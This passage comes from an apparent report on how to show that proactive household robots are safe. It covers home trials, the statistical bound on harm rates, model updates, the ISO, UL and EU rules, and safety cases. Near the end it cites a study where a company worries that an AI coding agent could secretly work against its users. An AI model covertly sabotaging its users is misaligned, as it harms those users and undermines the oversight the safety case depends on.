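**Homes.** The trial begins with a few movements the household has permitted, such as rolling an empty trivet along the counter. Some robots have not reached this stage. Fox News reports that Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with an arm and a stop button, is certified only for laboratory and research use. Its maker, Hello Robot, plans pilots in homes and keeps a person involved in controlling or supervising the robot.

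To measure benefit, researchers could randomly assign homes to have either moving trivets or the same cameras and trivets with movement turned off. They would count burns, spills and useful deliveries, and measure the time people spend putting things back. Switching the system on and off in the same home would need fewer households but could overstate the benefit, because people who stopped checking the counter while the system was on might burn it more often once the system was off.

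### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose the system completes *n* actions without harming anyone. If each action has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the actions are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

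If a trial records no harm in n independent actions, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. Showing at this confidence level that fewer than 1 action in 10,000 causes harm therefore takes 30,000 actions without harm. Thirty homes with 20 actions a day each would produce that many in 50 days.

By comparison, the physical trials in *LEASH* have 13 runs for each combination of model and safety method. Even if one combination caused no harm in any of them, its true rate could be as high as 21 percent. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 23 percent, because it is slightly too high for small numbers.)

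One harmful event raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The trial would then need about 47,400 actions in total to support the same claim, which means another 29 days without further harm. Researchers have to define harm before they start, or they will be tempted to reclassify the event as a near miss.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the harm. At 20 actions a day, that rate means one harmful event per home every 500 days. Many people would accept that for a spilled glass of water, but not for a burned child. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 137 years in the same 30 homes. Counting harmless actions therefore can't show that serious injuries are rare enough, so that part of the argument has to rest on limits on speed, force and heat that engineers can test directly.

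The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent, but a thousand actions in one kitchen are in many ways the same test repeated. The danger may be a feature of the home, such as a glass table that the cameras don't detect. If 30 homes are tested without an accident, the same formula gives 3/30, so as many as about 10 percent of homes could still have such a problem. Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday Robotics, told the Florida television station WFTV that robots can appear capable in places they have seen before but struggle in a home with a different layout.

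Researchers who tested the trivet in 300 homes for five days each would record the same 30,000 actions and could rule out a problem that affects more than 1 percent of homes. But five days is too short for people to come to depend on the trivet. A sound trial would need many homes for a short time and some of them for much longer. It would also need homes with children, pets and clutter, though the owners of those homes may be the least likely to volunteer.

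Updates weaken the result further, because the record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. If the developer replaces the model every 30 days, the 30 homes complete only 18,000 actions with each version, so no version reaches 30,000. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of its model in all 30 homes, and a safety trial should do the same. This may not be possible for a household system that depends on a model in the cloud, if the provider changes that model during the trial.

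Learning in the home is also a kind of update. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests how learning affects safety by having agents learn from 269 harmless tasks in SafeAgentBench before they face 269 hazardous ones. A system that has spent a month learning one family's habits needs a similar check, even if everything it learned was harmless.

Some test evidence remains valid when a developer changes the language model. The new model doesn't affect how hard a clutch can push, and a safety filter that never receives the inferred goal works the same way as before. Developers can also quickly find new false triggers by running the new model on old shadow recordings and reviewing every decision that differs, although the recordings can't show how people would respond to those triggers.

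### What the rules require

ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, covers robots that serve people, assist their movements or carry them. Manufacturers have to identify hazards and remove them through design where possible, then add protective devices, and rely on instructions only for the risks that remain. The standard lets manufacturers address wrong autonomous decisions by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. It also covers hazards to people who don't notice the robot. But it doesn't set an acceptable rate of wrong decisions. The standard could apply to a rolling trivet, as a robot that serves people, but hardly to a shelf that folds out of a wall. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots in general, which would clarify the trivet's status more than the shelf's.

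UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, from the organisation that wrote the garage door standard. It covers electric shock, fire and batteries as well as hazards from movement. Manufacturers can normally choose whether to seek certification, because US law doesn't make the standard compulsory as it does the garage door rules.

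The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It leaves most household appliances to the EU's rules on electrical and radio equipment but explicitly covers electrically operated furniture. The shelf would therefore fall under it, while a wheeled trivet might count as an appliance. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions in a way its operators can understand. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

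The requirement for a defined task is awkward to apply to a proactive system, which by definition isn't given a task. A definition such as "help the people in this room" would hardly limit what the system does. A list of permitted movements, such as rolling a trivet along one counter for one cook, could serve as the definition, and the safety filter could enforce the movement space.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes safety components of products that need an outside safety assessment. Broadly, AI is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people. Providers of high-risk AI must manage risks, check the training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed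 these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. During the negotiations, lawmakers debated whether machinery should follow the duties directly or through the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers need to work from the amended text.

Using a simple filter to enforce every limit makes the most sense for safety, but it could take the language model outside these duties. A manufacturer can argue that the model is not a safety component because its mistakes can't hurt anyone. That argument is fair only if the filter covers every hazard, and a filter based on distance wouldn't stop a system from moving a man's tablets and confusing him about whether he had taken them.

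The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An office that brought people coffee because they looked sad could break this rule. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the act, so a system could still infer that someone is tired and needs a chair.

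None of these four sets of rules specifies how certain a system must be about what someone wants before it moves an object. They also don't set a maximum rate of false triggers, describe a test of whether the system stays still when it should, or specify whose permission is needed to move something in a shared room. A manufacturer could comply with all four and still sell a cabinet that gently rolls out a hundred times a day when nobody needs it.

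### Assembling a safety case

A safety case can fill some of this gap. It is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each claim. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. This table outlines one for an empty trivet in a kitchen.

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
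| It seldom moves when nobody wants it to | Shadow mode with blind review, including days without any need | More unwanted starts than the household agreed to |
| Its movement can't seriously hurt a hand | Force tests with soft dummies, and filter tests with late or missing sensor data | A contact above the limit, or a new base |
| People are better off with it | Comparison with homes where the trivets don't move | As many burns and spills as in those homes |
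| The evidence applies to this kitchen | A check of the lighting, blind spots, surfaces and residents | New furniture, a new resident or a model update |

The last claim is the easiest to leave out, because a manufacturer can gather the evidence for the others without visiting the buyer's home. An installer could check a kitchen once, but the residents would have to report later changes, or the system would have to detect them and stop moving things until someone repeats the check.

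*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses an imaginary company, RobotCorp, to show how a safety case changes with the technology. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people and has an adequate safety case for software written by humans. When its chief executive wants an AI agent to write some of the code, the safety team concentrates on the new risks that the agent could make mistakes or secretly work against its users.

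A company that replaces the language model in a kitchen could likewise keep its argument about the clutch and re-examine the one about inference. It would also have to look for unstated ways the old argument depended on the old model. For example, if the previous model rarely moved anything while a child was in the room, nobody may have noticed that the filter couldn't detect a child behind the table leg.
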